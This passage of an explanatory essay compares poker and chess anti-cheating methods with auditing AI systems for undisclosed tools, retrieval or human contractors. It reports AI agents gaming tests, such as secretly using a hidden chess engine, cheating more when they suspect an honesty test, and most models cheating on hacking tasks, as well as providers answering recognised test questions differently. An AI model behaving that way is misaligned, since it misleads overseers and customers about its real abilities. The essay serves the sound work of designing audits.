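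Those figures probably overstate how well the test works, because the simulated help always arrives one move after the hard position. If a player used the engine on the hard move itself, the test's main signal would average about zero. An AI auditor who looked for one pattern of help could miss a different one in the same way.

Strong unaided performance also resembles aided performance in both settings. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that expert Go players began making better decisions once open-source programs let them study how AI reasoned about the game. A detector trained on their older games might wrongly flag some of that improvement as cheating. Similarly, a new language model's training may cover facts that its predecessor had to look up. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports expert-level poker from language models with no special training or solver, so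 strong play by a language model is no longer good evidence of a hidden solver.

### Where an AI auditor has the advantage

In the earlier examples, only about one poker hand in 20 contained a hard decision, and a poker site has to wait for those hands to come up. An AI auditor can choose to ask only hard questions and repeat each one 100 times to see how much the answers vary.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) compares AI evaluation with supervised human exams such as the SAT. It proposes keeping questions secret until the test, giving them to every model at the same time and never reusing them. This would stop an agent from finding published answers, but it would probably do little against a tool that can answer new questions. Poker solvers can still help a player even though nearly every deal is new.

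Planting a fact is a better way to expose retrieval, but poker sites have no direct equivalent. They can't deal a special hand to a suspect in a real-money game without being unfair to everyone at the table. A solver company could come closer by showing each customer one randomly chosen action, instead of the usual percentages, when two actions are equally good. Over 20 such decisions, a player who had never seen the recommendations would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching them all. However, the company would have to cooperate with the site, and its honest customers would get a less useful study tool.

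An AI auditor's largest advantage over a poker site is being able to run the same system with its connections cut, which measures its unaided level directly. A poker site has to estimate a player's unaided level, and a small error in that estimate can hide help on a fifth of hard decisions, however many hands the site checks. An isolated run removes most of this problem.

Suppose hidden help raises an AI system's score from 80% to 83%. If the system otherwise repeats its answers exactly, and the help never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the connected and isolated runs will differ on 3% of questions, and the connected run will be right each time. The average *z*-score over *n* questions is then √(0.03*n*), which reaches 4 at about 530 questions. If ordinary variation also changes 5% of answers in each direction, the auditor needs about 2,300 questions to reach the same score. In poker,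 comparing a player with their own past took about 5,700 hard decisions in each period to tell 80% from 83%. But an isolated run can't expose a helper inside the isolated system, such as a second model on the same server.

An auditor with access can also read the system's code, whereas a poker site can't search a player's memory or phone. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes a study in which AI agents wrote chess engines. Early versions of one engine, styled with the web language CSS, silently used an existing Python library for the chess work. To catch such shortcuts, the researchers read each engine's core code and searched it for imported chess libraries. They also checked that the program used to test an engine was independent of it.

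### Where an AI auditor is at a disadvantage

A solver can estimate how much expected value each poker action loses, even when nobody else has faced that exact situation. Many requests to AI systems, such as those for legal advice or a business plan, have no comparable standard. A benchmark has an answer key, but an auditor can't use it to determine how many questions the system should get right by itself.

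A chess or poker investigator can compare a suspect with other people of similar skill, as Regan does in chess. A newly released AI model may have no close equivalent, and its developer may be the only company that can run it. Older models are a poor comparison if the new one is supposed to be better.

An AI system may not have a single unaided level of performance, because its performance depends on its instructions, how long it can reason and the software around it. Phan and colleagues ran the same agents both in the model makers' own software and in a general-purpose program. Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate was 41.6% in its maker's software and 96.6% in the general-purpose program. Cheating rates measure conduct rather than ability, but the difference shows how much the same model's behaviour can change with its setup. An auditor therefore has to specify the whole configuration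 when defining "unaided".

An AI service's configuration may also change between tests. A human player usually improves over months, but a company can replace a model overnight. If a service improves between two audits, the auditor may need logs or an isolated run to tell whether the company added a tool or changed the model.

An AI audit may also fail to reflect normal use. A poker site scores the games that people play for money, so a cheat can't behave honestly during the test and cheat afterwards. An AI auditor often sends test questions, and a provider that recognises them can answer with the declared model alone.

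The model's own behaviour may change too, even if the provider does nothing. When Phan and colleagues added the instruction "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work," GPT-6 Astra's average score on their cheating scale fell from 47.4% to 4.2%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 74.9% to 79.6%. An audit that adds such an instruction may therefore miss cheating that happens without it.

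Recognising a test doesn't always make an agent behave better. Agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs where they expressed suspicion that someone was testing their honesty, compared with 62.3% of the other runs. The difference doesn't show that suspicion causes cheating, because an agent that finds the planted clue has both more reason to be suspicious and a better chance to cheat.

### Study or assistance?

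*Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) gives the usual rule that using an engine to find the best moves is analysis after a game but cheating during one. Similarly, poker sites let players memorise solver output but forbid them to look it up during a hand.

Training an AI model on a tool's output is similar to a poker player studying with a solver. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes chess models trained on positions from 10 million human games, which the researchers had annotated with evaluations from the engine Stockfish 16. The largest models played at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They did not need Stockfish during play, because training had stored an approximation of its evaluations in their parameters. Cutting such a model's outside connections would not lower its score. An auditor would be right to conclude that it was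 playing unaided, even though its skill came from an engine.

*SpinGPT* (2025) describes a similar approach, training a language model to prefer the action a poker solver rated highest. When an equilibrium mixes two equally good actions, rewarding only one of them doesn't teach the model how often the solver uses each.

Studying a tool's output may be much less effective than using the tool. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, compared the two using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It played 100 games of limit hold'em against each of four poker programs. Before poker training, it lost an average of 121.6 chips per opponent. After training on about 5,000 worked examples and practising with feedback from a solver, it lost an average of 77.6. A version that could call a solver during play won an average of 45.0. In this case, an auditor would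 have good reason to care whether the model could still call the solver during play, though the samples are small and a larger model might learn much more from the same training.

Retrieval counts as assistance under the poker rule. A player who consults a library of stored solutions during play is getting help, even if someone computed the solutions years earlier. By the same reasoning, a document store is outside help for a language model, while facts in its parameters are part of what it has learned. This distinction is practical even when both are on the same server and contain the same sentence, because retrieval is a separate step that a log can record and an auditor can switch off.

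Some systems don't fit either category well. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol played chess before and after practising. At first it chose every move itself, and in one game its 11th move lost a pawn and then a knight. During practice it wrote its own chess engine and saved it for later games. In one of those games, against the same level of opponent, the engine picked every move and won by checkmate on move 42.

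Writing the engine was part of the agent's practice, but running it during the game looks like assistance. A poker player who programmed a solver would still break the rules by consulting it during a hand. The agent's result could be a fair measure of what it can achieve with tools it has built, but it would be misleading as a measure of how well the language model chooses chess moves by itself.

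Unlike in poker, studying for an AI test can itself spoil the result. CAISI distinguishes between a model trained on a benchmark's data and an agent that finds the solution during the test. Only the second involves outside help during the test, but both can make a score a poor guide to performance on new problems. *Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) cites findings that 25–50% of evaluation datasets appear in training data. It also notes that optimal strategies for popular games such as chess are widely available online, which makes it hard to separate reasoning from memory.

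Memorising a benchmark's answers is most like learning the order of the deck before a poker game. Knowing the deck helps only with those particular cards, whereas studying general strategy with a solver prepares a player for new hands. An auditor may therefore need to ask about training data, to find out whether the model has seen the answers, as well as about live connections, to find out whether it can get outside help during the test.

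### Does the source of an answer matter?

Someone could object that poker is the wrong comparison for AI audits because tool use is normal in AI products, and customers often want a system to search the web or use a calculator. On this view, an auditor should check only whether the company told the truth about its product.

A poker player who secretly uses a solver takes money from opponents who agreed to play under the same rules. Someone who asks an AI system a question usually has no opponent, and benefits if a search makes the answer better. Phan and colleagues make a similar distinction for mathematical proofs. An agent that consults an existing proof may be doing what an ordinary user wants, but the same action is cheating if the user has asked for independent work or is testing the agent's ability.

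Dai and colleagues built a model that calls a solver, and it is a legitimate research system because they disclose that it does so. At a GGPoker table, the same calls would be real-time assistance. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* announced a poker tournament for AI models. The organiser's rules would determine whether a solver-calling model could fairly enter a contest like that.

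Small differences in a test's stated conditions can also change what an agent does. Phan and colleagues repeated an earlier chess test whose instructions said it measured the ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". GPT-6 Astra used a hidden engine in 90% of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When the researchers changed the instructions to say that the test measured chess ability "with other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%. Each figure is based on 20 games. Neither version explicitly forbids an engine, but no agent could meet the first version's goal through its own play, so it would be unfair to treat engine use as an equally clear breach in both.

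The source of an answer can matter even when nobody has lied, because a score that depends on leaked solutions may not predict how a system will handle a new problem. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) found that 21 of 22 models cheated on hacking tasks under ordinary test conditions. It recommends separating the pass rate, which includes successes obtained by cheating, from a solve rate that excludes them. Readers who see only the pass rate can't tell how much of it reflects real ability.

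Customers may have other reasons to care. A human contractor who answers some questions may see confidential information. If two services get an answer from the same web page, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. A system that relies on search may also become much less accurate when the search engine is unavailable, as the gap between Kale's tests with and without search suggests.

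Checking only for false statements also has a practical problem. A company can avoid making any by describing its product as "AI-powered" and giving no details. The auditor would then have nothing to test, even if contractors were answering every question.

The objection is right that undisclosed search in a product that never claimed to work without it isn't cheating in the way that using a solver at a poker table is. But an auditor still has to investigate where answers come from to find out whether a claim such as "unaided" is true. If the company has made no such claim, the auditor can report the source without accusing anyone of a breach.

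Programming contests have a similar problem with contestants who use AI. *FAIR* (2025) studies these contests and proposes rules inspired by chess. One suggestion from its interviews was to run two tracks, one that permits AI and one for humans only. AI companies could likewise publish one score with tools and another without them. Customers could then see how much the tools contribute, and companies would lose much of their reason to hide them.

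The company's description would also have to be specific enough to test. "Our assistant uses advanced AI" fits almost any arrangement. If the company instead said "Claude Fable 5.2 writes every answer, it may search the web, and no person sees the question", an auditor could check those claims against routing logs, network records and the company's contracts with outside workers.
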